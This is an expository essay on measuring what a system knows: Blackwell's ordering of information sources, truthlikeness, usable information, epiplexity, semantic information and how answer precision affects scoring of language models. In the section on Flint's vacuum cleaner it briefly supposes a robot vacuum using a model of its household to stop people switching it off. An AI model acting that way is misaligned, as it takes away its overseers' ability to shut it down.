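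QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture with computed examples, gives another equivalent condition. It uses measures of uncertainty that no source can raise on average, such as entropy and the chance that one's best guess is wrong. B is a garbling of C exactly when, by every such measure, C leaves no more uncertainty on average than B does. The original noisy and patchy records fail this condition in both directions, because the noisy record leaves more entropy than the patchy one (0.47 bits against 0.40) but a smaller chance of a wrong guess (10 per cent against 20).

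A coarser description of a system is a garbling of the finer one without any randomness, because the fine state determines the coarse one. It is therefore never better than the finer description for any decision. This result is stronger than the data processing inequality, which implies only that the coarser description carries no more bits of information.

### Sources that nobody can rank

Blackwell's ranking is only partial, since in many pairs of sources neither is a garbling of the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple pair, which one can picture as two detectors for a lamp that is on half the time. One detector rings 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is off and never when it is on. For the other detector, on and off are swapped. By symmetry, both carry the same amount of information about the lamp, about 0.76 bits.

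Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, work through this example with a payoff of 2 for correctly reporting one state and 1 for correctly reporting the other. If "off" is the state worth 2, the detector that rings for "off" yields 1.40 on average and the one that rings for "on" yields 1.45, because the first sometimes misses the more valuable state and the second sometimes misses the less valuable one. Swapping the payoffs swaps these averages.

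Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, notes that a source can carry more bits than another under every distribution of the fact in question and still not be better for every decision. For example, unless the object's position is already certain, the patchy record carries more bits than the noisy record however likely the object is to be in the front half, but it is not better for every decision.

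The two records also show how the case Treanor calls unintelligible can arise. If the patchy record is blank at most 20 per cent of the time, it is at least as good as the noisy one for every decision. As the blanks become more frequent, its advantage shrinks, and beyond 20 per cent the two can no longer be ranked. Treanor could reply that one record may still contain more knowledge, even if they can't be ranked by usefulness. But that reply requires a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on use, and in this case entropy and the chance of a wrong guess rank the two records differently.

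Several researchers have proposed ways to rank more pairs of sources. Lämmel and Shikhman study Claude Shannon's ordering, which also allows the fact to be scrambled before the source observes it. Under this ordering the two lamp detectors are equivalent, because exchanging "on" and "off" turns one into the other. However, a higher-ranked source may be worse for some decisions. Lämmel and Shikhman prove that, for a fact with two equally likely values and sources with two outputs, no restriction on the payoffs makes the ordering match the decisions exactly.

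*Blackwell without Priors* (2025) offers a ranking that covers more pairs of sources than Blackwell's. It agrees with his wherever his applies and could serve as a secondary criterion elsewhere. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, considers Blackwell's order arguably the most natural of the many available. It is also the least controversial, because it ranks one source above another only when every decision-maker would agree. Any rule that ranks the remaining pairs has to favour some decision-makers over others.

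### More bits and a lower payoff

Rauh and colleagues give a stranger example, in which the result also depends on the domain level. X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and S is a fact with three possible values. The coarse fact f(S) is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The full set of possibilities is:

| X1 | X2 | S | f(S) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
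| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |

The first domain is f(S), which equals 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is about 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, f(S) is 0. If X1 is 1, f(S) is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X1 therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so X1 carries 0.311 bits about f(S). The calculation for X2 is identical, and neither bit is better than the other for any decision about f(S).

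Now take S itself as the domain. Its values 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so H(S) ≈ 1.561 bits. The entropies that remain after seeing one of the bits are

H(S|X1=0) = 1, H(S|X1=1) = 1.5, with an average of 1.25;

H(S|X2=0) ≈ 0.811, H(S|X2=1) = 1, with an average of about 0.906.

X1 therefore carries 0.311 bits about S, and X2 carries roughly 0.656 bits. Rauh and colleagues report about 0.415 bits for H(S|X2=0), but their probabilities give 0.811 bits.

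In their decision problem, an agent sees one of the bits and then chooses action 0 or action 1. Action 0 earns 1 if S is 1, action 1 earns 1 if S is 2, and otherwise the agent earns nothing. With X1, the best rule is to match the action to the bit, which succeeds half the time whether the bit is 0 or 1. With X2, the agent succeeds only a quarter of the time when the bit is 0 and half the time when it is 1, for an average of 3/8.

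An agent who saw neither bit could also earn 3/8 by always choosing action 0. X2's 0.656 bits are therefore worth nothing in this decision, although they are valuable in others. If the agent instead earns 1 for guessing the exact value of S, X2 does better:

| | Neither bit | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about f(S) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Bits about S | 0 | 0.311 | 0.656 |
| Payoff in the decision of Rauh and colleagues | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
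| Payoff for guessing S | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 |

Rauh and colleagues call this paradoxical. X1 reveals information about S only through f(S), and X2 is just as good a guide to f(S), so one would expect X2 to be at least as good as X1 for any decision about S.

X1 gives a higher payoff than X2 because fewer of its misleading readings lose a reward. An agent who knew f(S) would choose action 0 when it is 0 and action 1 when it is 1, and would earn 5/8. Each bit is misleading a quarter of the time, reading 1 although f(S) is 0. For X1, half of these readings occur when S is 0, where no action earns anything, so a mistake loses nothing. For X2, all of them occur when S is 1, where each mistake loses a reward. The mistakes therefore reduce the payoff by 1/8 with X1, to 1/2, and by 1/4 with X2, to 3/8.

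These results are consistent because the mutual information between X2 and S includes information that distinguishes S = 0 from S = 1, which doesn't help with the decision. The choice of action matters only when S is 1 or 2. If we consider only those cases, X1 carries about 0.42 bits about S and X2 only about 0.17. The same calculation shows that Rauh and colleagues are mistaken when they say that X2 carries at least as much information about S as X1 does, whatever the probabilities of S's values.

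The example is also consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which implies that coarse-graining a sensor's output can never improve the sensor for any decision, because X1 is not a garbling of X2. A source that behaves like X1 results from coarse-graining what X2 measures, by replacing S with f(S) and then drawing a reading with the probabilities that X2 has given f(S). Coarse-graining the world before a sensor measures it can therefore improve the sensor for a particular decision.

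### Closeness to the truth

Some judgements about who knows more seem to concern neither bits nor payoffs. Treanor imagines that Smith learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia, while Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure and memorising the readings. For every basic truth that Smith learns, Jones learns one too. Jones might even learn more bits, since each reading is hard to predict. Treanor thinks that Smith still knows far more, because Smith's picture of the world resembles the real world much more closely than Jones's does.

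Philosophers of science have tried to define this kind of likeness, partly because they want to say that a false theory can improve on an earlier false theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the example of the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so the claims that there are nine and that there are nine billion are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because it ignores how far apart the possible answers are.

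For claims that aren't about numbers, one proposal is to count mistakes about basic features. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "not hot, rainy, windy" makes one mistake and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" makes three, so the first seems closer to the truth.

In 1974 the philosopher David Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and Arizonan if it is hot if and only if it is windy. One can describe every state of the weather by saying whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan:

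| | Ordinary description | Mistakes | Miller's description | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

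Forecast A is closest to the truth in one vocabulary and furthest from it in the other. Neither vocabulary is logically simpler, so we can't reject Miller's on the grounds that "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy". Someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

One reply is that some vocabularies are privileged because their words pick out real divisions in nature, and "Minnesotan" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who do not know which vocabulary is privileged can hardly estimate how close a theory is to the truth. In the ordinary vocabulary, someone who learns only that it is rainy can conclude that Forecast A is closer to the truth than Forecast B, because the forecasts agree about everything except rain. In Miller's vocabulary this conclusion doesn't follow. Evidence about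 which features cause things might help to identify the real divisions, but even then it would be strange if a weather forecaster had to settle which divisions are real before judging which forecast is closer to the truth.

Pavel Tichý, who had proposed counting mistakes in this way, replied that the two vocabularies do not express the same propositions. The truth and Forecast A differ in one feature in the ordinary vocabulary, but their supposed translations into Miller's vocabulary differ in all three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on how similar it is to other possibilities, the translations are inexact and Miller's argument fails. A drawback of this reply is that two groups of forecasters who watch the same sky may be unable to make the same claim about it, and one group may be close to the truth while the other is far from it.

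In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth stay the same under translation. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* accordingly calculates closeness relative to a system of concepts, and accepts that, relative to Miller's system, Forecast C is closer to the truth than Forecast A.

This seems right, but it leaves open which concepts to use. The question a person wants to answer can often settle that. A walker deciding whether to pack an umbrella and a windproof jacket should count mistakes about rain and wind, and will prefer Forecast A. A farmer whose crop scorches in hot, dry weather and rots in cold, wet weather needs to know whether the weather is Minnesotan, which Forecast C gets right and Forecast A gets wrong. Once a question is chosen, the ranking is no longer arbitrary. But Smith and Jones are not trying to answer any particular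 question, so it is harder to say which one to use for them.

Miller's argument also applies to measures that count answered questions, but not to the number of bits a system has about the weather as a whole. Suppose that heat, rain and wind are independent, that each occurs half the time, and that an instrument records only whether it is raining. Its record gives 1 of the 3 bits about the weather in either vocabulary, because both distinguish the same eight possibilities. But if the domain is a list of three yes-or-no questions, the record answers one of them in the ordinary vocabulary and none in Miller's. Knowing whether it is raining doesn't change the probability that the weather is hot, the probability that it is Minnesotan or the probability that it is Arizonan.

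### What a comparison has to specify

A claim that A knows more than B must specify the domain's level of abstraction. X1 and X2 are equally good sources about f(S), but neither is better for every decision about S. A ranking carries over from a fine domain to a coarser one. If A is at least as good as B for every decision about S, it is also at least as good for every decision about f(S), because decisions about f(S) are also decisions about S. Rauh and colleagues' example shows that a ranking for f(S) need not carry over to S.

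Once the domain is fixed, the claim that one system knows more than another may need no further specification. If B's record is a garbling of A's, then A is at least as well informed as B, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. Miller's argument doesn't change this case, because one can treat each possible forecast as an action and its closeness to the truth as the payoff, and A will then do at least as well as B on average in any vocabulary.

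If neither record is a garbling of the other, the speaker has to say either which decisions matter or how much weight each question in the domain should have, and also which measure they are using. "The computer with the patchy record knows more about where the object is" is true if the measure is bits and false if it is the percentage of correct guesses. Context often supplies these details when people leave them out. Someone who needs a boiler repaired can say that Ann knows more about boilers than Bob without giving a formula.

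Blackwell's ranking also assumes that users can work out the best action from whatever a source gives them, however hard that is. It therefore ranks a record in a secret code equal to the same record in plain text.

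## Information a system contains and information it can use

Flint's most serious objection to equating knowledge with mutual information involves two computers. One saves every image from its camera, while the other uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings and then deletes them. By the data processing inequality, the first has at least as much information about the surroundings as the second. Flint was willing to say that the first computer has some knowledge, but he found it strange that replacing sensor data with a model derived from it should always mean a loss of knowledge.

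Choosing a different level of abstraction doesn't obviously help. The imprint on a computer's metal case disappears at a level that ignores individual electrons, but the saved images don't. The recorder stores them as ones and zeros, just as the other computer stores its model. Changing the domain doesn't help either. If the domain is whether a particular person will open the door when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into it, the images still carry at least as much information about the answer as any model computed from them. We could describe the disk at a level that includes the model but not the images, but we would need a reason to leave the images out.

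In a later discussion, Flint compared four sources of knowledge about chemistry: a textbook, the journal papers from which one could in principle work out everything in the textbook, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus and materials that produced the data. Each can answer more yes-or-no questions than the one before it, but answering them takes more effort. Every new experiment with the apparatus adds information, whereas getting from the data to the papers and from the papers to the textbook takes only computation, if the writers used nothing else. A chemist who wants to make a particular molecule will still use the textbook. The data may contain the same answer, but among many others the chemist doesn't need, such as the weight of one flask.

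Flint asked how to define effort, and how to define the usefulness or generality of the questions a source can answer. Work in machine learning suggests definitions of effort, and work in physics suggests a definition of usefulness or generality.

### What a limited user can extract

One way to define effort is to specify what the user of a record is able to compute. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) represent the user by 𝒱, the set of prediction rules that the user can run. Each rule q takes a record M and gives a probability to every possible answer to a question Y. If it gives the true answer a probability of 1/2, the cost is 1 bit. If it gives the true answer a probability of 1/8, the cost is 3 bits, and if it is certain of the true answer, the cost is zero. The lowest average cost that the user can achieve with the record is

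H_𝒱(Y|M) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y|M)],

where inf stands for the lowest value over all the rules q in 𝒱. Let H_𝒱(Y|∅) be the lowest average cost without the record. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(M → Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|M).

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a more limited user it is smaller or the same, as long as the user can state the prior probabilities of the answers. It is never negative if the user can ignore the record.

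Of the two chips that jointly recorded which half of the container an object was in, one stores a coin toss and the other stores whether the toss matches the object's half. If the user has time to read only one chip, they are left guessing with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is zero, even though the two chips together have 1 bit of mutual information with the object's half. If a program then compares the two chips and writes the answer on a third, the user can read the third chip, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The program makes no new measurement of the object, and the mutual information is still 1 bit.

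Encrypted text works in the same way on a larger scale. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but reading it quickly requires the matching private key. Suppose a computer generates a fresh pair of keys on each run, encrypts the number of the object's bay together with some random padding, and saves only the encrypted message and the public key. A user with unlimited time could try every private key until one fitted, so the record carries the full 3 bits about which of the eight bays the object is in. If the cipher is secure, a user with an ordinary computer and an hour can do little better than guess, so the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to 3 bits, a gain that Blackwell's ranking does not reflect. Computation can therefore increase usable information, so the data processing inequality can fail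 for it, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

Usable information gives the right answer about the data recorder, up to a point. A user with a few seconds to spare might predict from the vacuum's model whether someone will open the door, but could hardly do so from a thousand hours of video. However, 𝒱 limits only the time it takes to run a rule, not to find one, which Finzi and colleagues consider a drawback. If the computer had used the same keys on every run, 𝒱 would have contained a fast rule with the private key built in, and the encrypted message would have counted as usable even if nobody had the key. Similarly, 𝒱 may contain a fast rule with a good theory of human psychology built in, which might predict what the household will do from a few minutes of video. The recordings would then score almost as well as the model.

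### Structure that a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the length of the rule as well. They call their measure epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Imagine sending someone a large dataset X in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and then spends log₂ 1/P(X) bits on whatever the program failed to predict. The program must run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises the expected total,

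|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is then the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the rest, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Roughly speaking, the first is the structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data, and the second is what looks random to that observer.

A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than giving every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. A good pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string. If the key has 100 bits, the string's ordinary entropy is at most 100 bits, however long it is. But an observer without the time to find the key has to treat every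 bit as random, so for that observer the string has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, like the coin tosses.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Let P₀ be the untrained network, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on the piece of data Zᵢ, and P_M the final network. Their simpler estimate is

|P*| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

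where the sum runs over all the training data. It is the area between the network's learning curve and its final level. If the cost of predicting a word falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 over a million words, for example, the estimate is one million bits. On random data the curve never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so both estimates are small.

This method is only a heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step, which typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly in these experiments.

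In one experiment, networks were given a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and had to predict the row that a fixed rule would produce after 48 steps. Finzi and colleagues measured the results for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the units that a network predicts one at a time. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so epiplexity and randomness were both low. Under rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, they made no progress, so randomness was high and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. Ordinary information theory treats all three cases alike, because the first row and the rule completely determine the last row and leave no uncertainty.

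The same measurements help explain why a recording may hold a lot of information but little knowledge. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, with 5 billion tokens of each, the images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity. More than 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail about individual pixels. A robot vacuum's recordings probably contain a lot of such detail, which a model of the household doesn't need.

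Epiplexity also depends on the observer. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others worked through 16 intermediate stages. When computing power was scarce, the direct approach gave the shorter total description. Its epiplexity rose with more computing power, probably because the networks were learning how particular patterns move and collide. Above a certain compute budget, the staged approach suddenly gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped. These networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

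This result makes epiplexity an awkward measure of knowledge. Someone who can apply the rule predicts the cells at least as well as someone who has learned a long list of shortcuts, and we would not normally say that the first person knows less about the cells. Finzi and colleagues also stress that a learner may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task. Epiplexity is better suited to comparing datasets by how much a limited learner has to learn to predict them. Measuring how much a system knows about a chosen domain still requires testing what a user can predict about that domain.

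Limiting the observer's computation does solve a different problem, which is how to measure knowledge of facts that could not have been otherwise. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which take up a few hundred bytes. Its trained network has tens of millions of parameters. The best move in any position follows from the rules, so for an observer with unlimited computation, a domain of such moves has zero entropy, and AlphaZero can have no mutual information with it. A player with limited time is uncertain about the best move, and AlphaZero's network reduces that uncertainty.

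### The map that nobody used

Flint also wanted to define a second quantity, usefulness. One proposal counts a system's information as knowledge when it leads to effective, goal-directed action. Flint (2021) illustrates this in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* with a computer searching for a satellite, with only enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has some chance of success wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it narrows its search to a smaller and smaller part of the sky, until its success depends heavily on whether the satellite is there.

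Flint turns this dependence into a test. A go-kart with a camera is planning its way round a right-hand bend when someone freezes the world and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The go-kart takes the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has already partly committed to turning right. A simpler go-kart drives straight ahead until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap doesn't affect it. The more a system's performance suffers from such a "kidnapping", on average over many similar environments, the more knowledge it had about the original environment. A go-kart that drives the same way as the simple one but saves all its sensor data to a hard drive does no worse after the swap, so by this test it has no more knowledge than the simple one.

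The test covers some cases that hardly look like knowledge, such as a parked go-kart whose steering rusts into the shape of whichever bend it stands on, so that it takes that bend well and any other badly. But the test does supply the missing reason for excluding recordings. In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth suggested thinking of agents as choosing an action for every possible state of the world, with the constraint that they must act alike in states they can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way. Similarly, one can group two states of a hard drive together if the go-kart would steer the same way in both. All possible recordings then fall into one group and carry zero bits about the track, while the plans of the more sophisticated go-kart fall into several. A system's actions can therefore determine the level at which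 to describe it.

Flint rejected the definition because of another example. Someone on a ship draws an accurate map of the coast as the ship sails along it, but the ship sinks before anybody uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition there was no knowledge on board. But a visitor could have watched the map being drawn, and it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

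One answer is that knowledge requires only a disposition to act. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and likewise the crew would have used the map if they had sailed home along the same coast. That imaginary voyage can be put to the kidnapping test. The map would have helped the ship pass the rocks safely, but off a different coast it would have misled the crew. The ship, crew and map together therefore knew the coast, even if they never got the chance to use that knowledge. This answer seems good for the ship.

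The appeal to dispositions works less well for the map alone. Suppose the crew have drowned and the map is floating in a sealed chest. Nothing in the chest is disposed to sail anywhere. A sailor who found the map could use it, but a programmer who found the go-kart's hard drive could also train a steering program on the recordings. If dispositions include what a system would do after any addition, the data recorder has knowledge again, but if they include only what it would do as it stands, the map in the chest has none. In a reply to Flint, Charlie Steiner argued that people count maps as knowledge because they expect somebody nearby to be able to read them. On this view, whether the map is knowledge depends on who might find it as well as on its atoms. A disposition is enough for a system that contains its own reader, but for anything else one has to specify a reader and how much work that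 reader can do.

### Information that helps a system to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure usefulness by a goal that they think almost every other goal presupposes, which is to go on existing. They call all correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that the system needs in order to persist. They find it as follows:

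1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a length of time and a probability distribution for their starting states.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system persists, which they call its viability. They mostly use negative entropy. By an estimate they cite, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium can take about 2^46,000,000 times as many arrangements in total as would make a living bacterium, so a system whose state could be almost anything is very unlikely to be alive.
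3. Choose a coarse-graining φ, which sorts the environment's states into groups. Scramble the starting states so that the system's state depends only on the group, replacing p(x|y) with p(x|φ(y)).
4. Let the scrambled and unscrambled versions develop under the same laws, and compare the system's viability at the end.
5. Do this for every coarse-graining. Among those that leave the viability unchanged, keep the one that preserves the least mutual information.

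The amount of semantic information is therefore

min I(X; φ(Y)), over every φ that leaves the viability unchanged.

If φ puts each state of the environment in its own group, nothing changes. If it puts them all in one group, it destroys all the mutual information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the resulting loss of viability the value of the information.

They give three examples. If someone swaps rocks between fields, about as many will crumble to dust within a year as would have anyway, so a rock's information about its field has very low value. A hurricane depends much more on its surroundings, because it draws energy from warm water and cold air. But hurricanes moved to other places with warm water and cold air will be about as intact an hour later as those left alone. Birds that have hidden food for the winter are different. If someone moves them to random forests, their memories will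 no longer match the hiding places, so more of them will starve within the year.

The method needs partial scrambling to identify which information matters. For example, an animal might have 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely places contains food, and 1,000 other bits about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Destroying all 1,001 bits would reduce its viability but would not show which of them mattered. The best partial scrambling destroys the 1,000 irrelevant bits and keeps the one about the food.

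Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts with exact information about the food's location, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food from a neighbouring place without moving, so it doesn't matter which of places 2, 3 and 4 contains the food. The best coarse-graining groups those three and leaves places 1 and 5 separate. The groups have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the semantic information is about 1.37 bits, roughly 60 per cent of the total.

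That figure reflects the agent's design as well as its needs. An agent that moved left unless the food was in place 5 would also always eat, but it would need only about 0.72 bits, enough to know whether the food was in place 5. The simulated agent needs more because it heads for wherever it thinks the food is. If the scrambling merged places 1 to 4, it would sometimes head right when the food was in place 1.

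For a definition of knowledge, the most interesting feature of the method is the coarse-graining, which sets the domain level by determining which differences between states of the environment count. Nobody has to choose it by hand. Once the goal, the time span and the probabilities are fixed, the system's own behaviour determines which differences it needs, although sometimes more than one set of differences would do. For example, an animal that knows about two sources of food but can reach only one of them could do without either piece of information, but not without both.

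The method easily rules out the imprints of human affairs on the orbiting rock's surface as semantic information, because scrambling them won't make the rock disintegrate any sooner. It also allows for information that does harm, as in a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. But survival is a narrow standard, since a historian's knowledge of Byzantine coins may do nothing to keep her alive. The vacuum's model of human psychology also has no semantic information as long as the vacuum never uses it, although Flint wanted a definition that would detect the model.

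### Tests and criticisms

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel, and turns towards any food its sensor detects. They added noise to the sensor so that the forager set off in a random direction within an arc centred on the food's direction and covering a fraction η of the full circle. The sensor then transfers log₂(1/η) bits per detection. A perfect sensor would transfer infinitely many bits, since specifying an exact direction takes infinitely many digits.

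In a simulation of 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels, noise up to a critical level made almost no difference to how long the forager lived. Beyond that level, its expected lifetime fell sharply. The reason is geometric. Suppose the forager can detect food from ten times the distance at which it can pick it up. A course less than about 6 degrees off will still pass close enough, and specifying a direction that precisely takes only about 5 bits. Additional bits about the direction would not help the forager reach the food.

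Other researchers have applied the approach to models closer to biology. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies it to a computational model of bacteria that follow chemical signals, and *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) to a model of drug delivery. The review *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes proposals for experiments with chemical flow reactors and synthetic cells. Simulations can show that the definition works as intended, but the forager's designers had already decided that it would live longer if it found food. An experiment on a real cell would be a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which correlations matter there.

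The choice of viability function is easy to criticize. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system rather than from an observer, yet they chose expected lifetime themselves, although they report similar results with other choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist supplies the function, and they hope that it may one day be possible to derive it from the dynamics. They also note that if viability is measured by negative entropy, a human who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having persisted, because both have low entropy.

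Whether a system has semantic information also depends on the time span, as the work on drug delivery emphasises. A bird's memory of its hiding places may determine whether it survives the year, but it probably makes no difference over the next ten minutes. The same bird in the same state therefore has semantic information about its hiding places over a year but not over ten minutes.

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops viability and instead measures how much the scrambling changes the system's future. This covers systems for which survival means little. But if every change counts equally, the data recorder seems to qualify again, because scrambling its recordings changes what will be on its disk tomorrow. Excluding it would require specifying which changes matter, which brings back something like a goal.

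### A user, a budget and a goal

How much these measures disagree is clearest in the case of Flint's vacuum cleaner. It might only record the household. It might also build a model of the people in it but never consult the model, or it might use the model to stop them from switching it off. Suppose that viability means staying switched on, and that the user is an engineer with a day to spare and no ready-made theory of the household:

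| | Recordings only | Unused model | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the household | Most | No more than the recordings | No more than the recordings |
| Usable information for the engineer | Little | Much | Much |
| Loss of performance after a kidnapping | None | None | Some |
| Semantic information | None | None | Some |

Of these measures, only usable information separates the unused model from the recordings, unless the tests based on action and survival include circumstances in which the vacuum would begin to use its model. Usable information is therefore the best of them for Flint's purpose. Researchers already work with limited users of this kind when they train probes, which are small models that read a stated fact from a larger model's internal states.

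The drawback is that a claim about knowledge now has to specify more than a system level and a domain level. For usable information, it must specify a user with a computing budget; for epiplexity, a time limit; for the kidnapping test, a range of tasks and environments; and for semantic information, a goal and a time span. What a system knows may then no longer seem to be a fact about the system.

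Strictly speaking, mutual information is not a fact about the system alone, since it also depends on how the world might have varied. But a quantity that depends on the surroundings can still be an objective fact about the system, just as a car's top speed on a level road is a fact about the car. The same can be true of usable information when the user is part of the system. The vacuum's planning program has a certain processor, a certain amount of memory and a fraction of a second before it must steer, so what it can extract from the vacuum's disk doesn't depend on who is asking.

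Goals are harder to find in this way, because the vacuum's behaviour so far may fit many different goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the divisions of the world and the time spans that give the most semantic information, and treating the resulting systems as agents. Such a method would help Flint's tester, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert left it for future work, and it would still need a viability function to start from.

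A textbook or a map can't use the information it contains. When people say that a textbook contains a lot of knowledge, they mean that an ordinary reader could extract it with reasonable effort, so the amount depends on the reader. The vacuum that only makes recordings is an intermediate case. Its present software can't learn anything about people from them, but an update that added a learning program might quickly change that without any new observations. Whether the vacuum is dangerous therefore depends on what it could extract with more resources, as well as what it can extract now.

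## Judging a language model's knowledge from answers of different precision

Unlike a textbook, a language model can use its information to answer questions, and people usually judge what it knows by its answers. Someone must first decide how precise a correct answer has to be, and that decision sets a domain level. For example, if the question is when Barack Obama was born and only "4 August 1961" counts as correct, every day is a separate possibility. A model that answers "1961" then gets no marks, just like one that answers "1861". If the year is enough, the first model gets full marks. Test designers seldom mention this choice. They usually write one reference answer per question, or several equally precise ones, and a program looks for a match.

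Test-takers also choose how precisely to answer, since they don't have to give the exact day of an event. A wrong answer may mean that a model knows nothing about the matter, or that it knows something but answered too precisely. Psychologists studied this choice in people long before anyone tested language models for it.

### How people choose a level of precision

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) described the choice of how precisely to answer as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, but it tells the listener less. In one of their studies, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and were also told the right answer, 159. Ninety per cent thought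 "140–150" was the better estimate, although only "50–300" included the right answer.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, asked 40 students to answer 40 numerical questions twice, once precisely and once coarsely. For example, they gave both a two-year and a ten-year interval for the fall of the Berlin Wall. For each question, the students then chose which answer they would offer as an expert witness before a government committee. The precise answers were right 32 per cent of the time and the coarse ones 75 per cent. The students chose the precise answer for 41 per cent of the questions, and 59 per cent of the answers they chose were right.

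The same students, with the same memories, could therefore score 32, 59 or 75 per cent. The scores of 32 and 75 per cent measure what they knew at two fixed levels of precision, while the 59 per cent also reflects how well they chose between the levels. They chose fairly well. The precise answer was right half the time when they preferred it, but would have been right only 21 per cent of the time when they preferred the coarse one.

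In a later experiment, the students could win money. A correct coarse answer earned 1 shekel, a correct precise answer earned 2 shekels on half the questions and 5 on the rest, and any wrong answer lost 1. If a student thinks the precise answer is right with probability p and the coarse one with probability q, the student should expect to earn 3p − 1 or 6p − 1 shekels on average from the precise answer and 2q − 1 from the coarse one. The precise answer is the better bet if p is more than two-thirds of q when it earns 2 shekels, or more than one-third of q when it earns 5. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) reports that the students gave precise answers more often when these earned more. However, they seem to have given the precise answer whenever they were confident enough in it, rather than comparing the expected payoffs.

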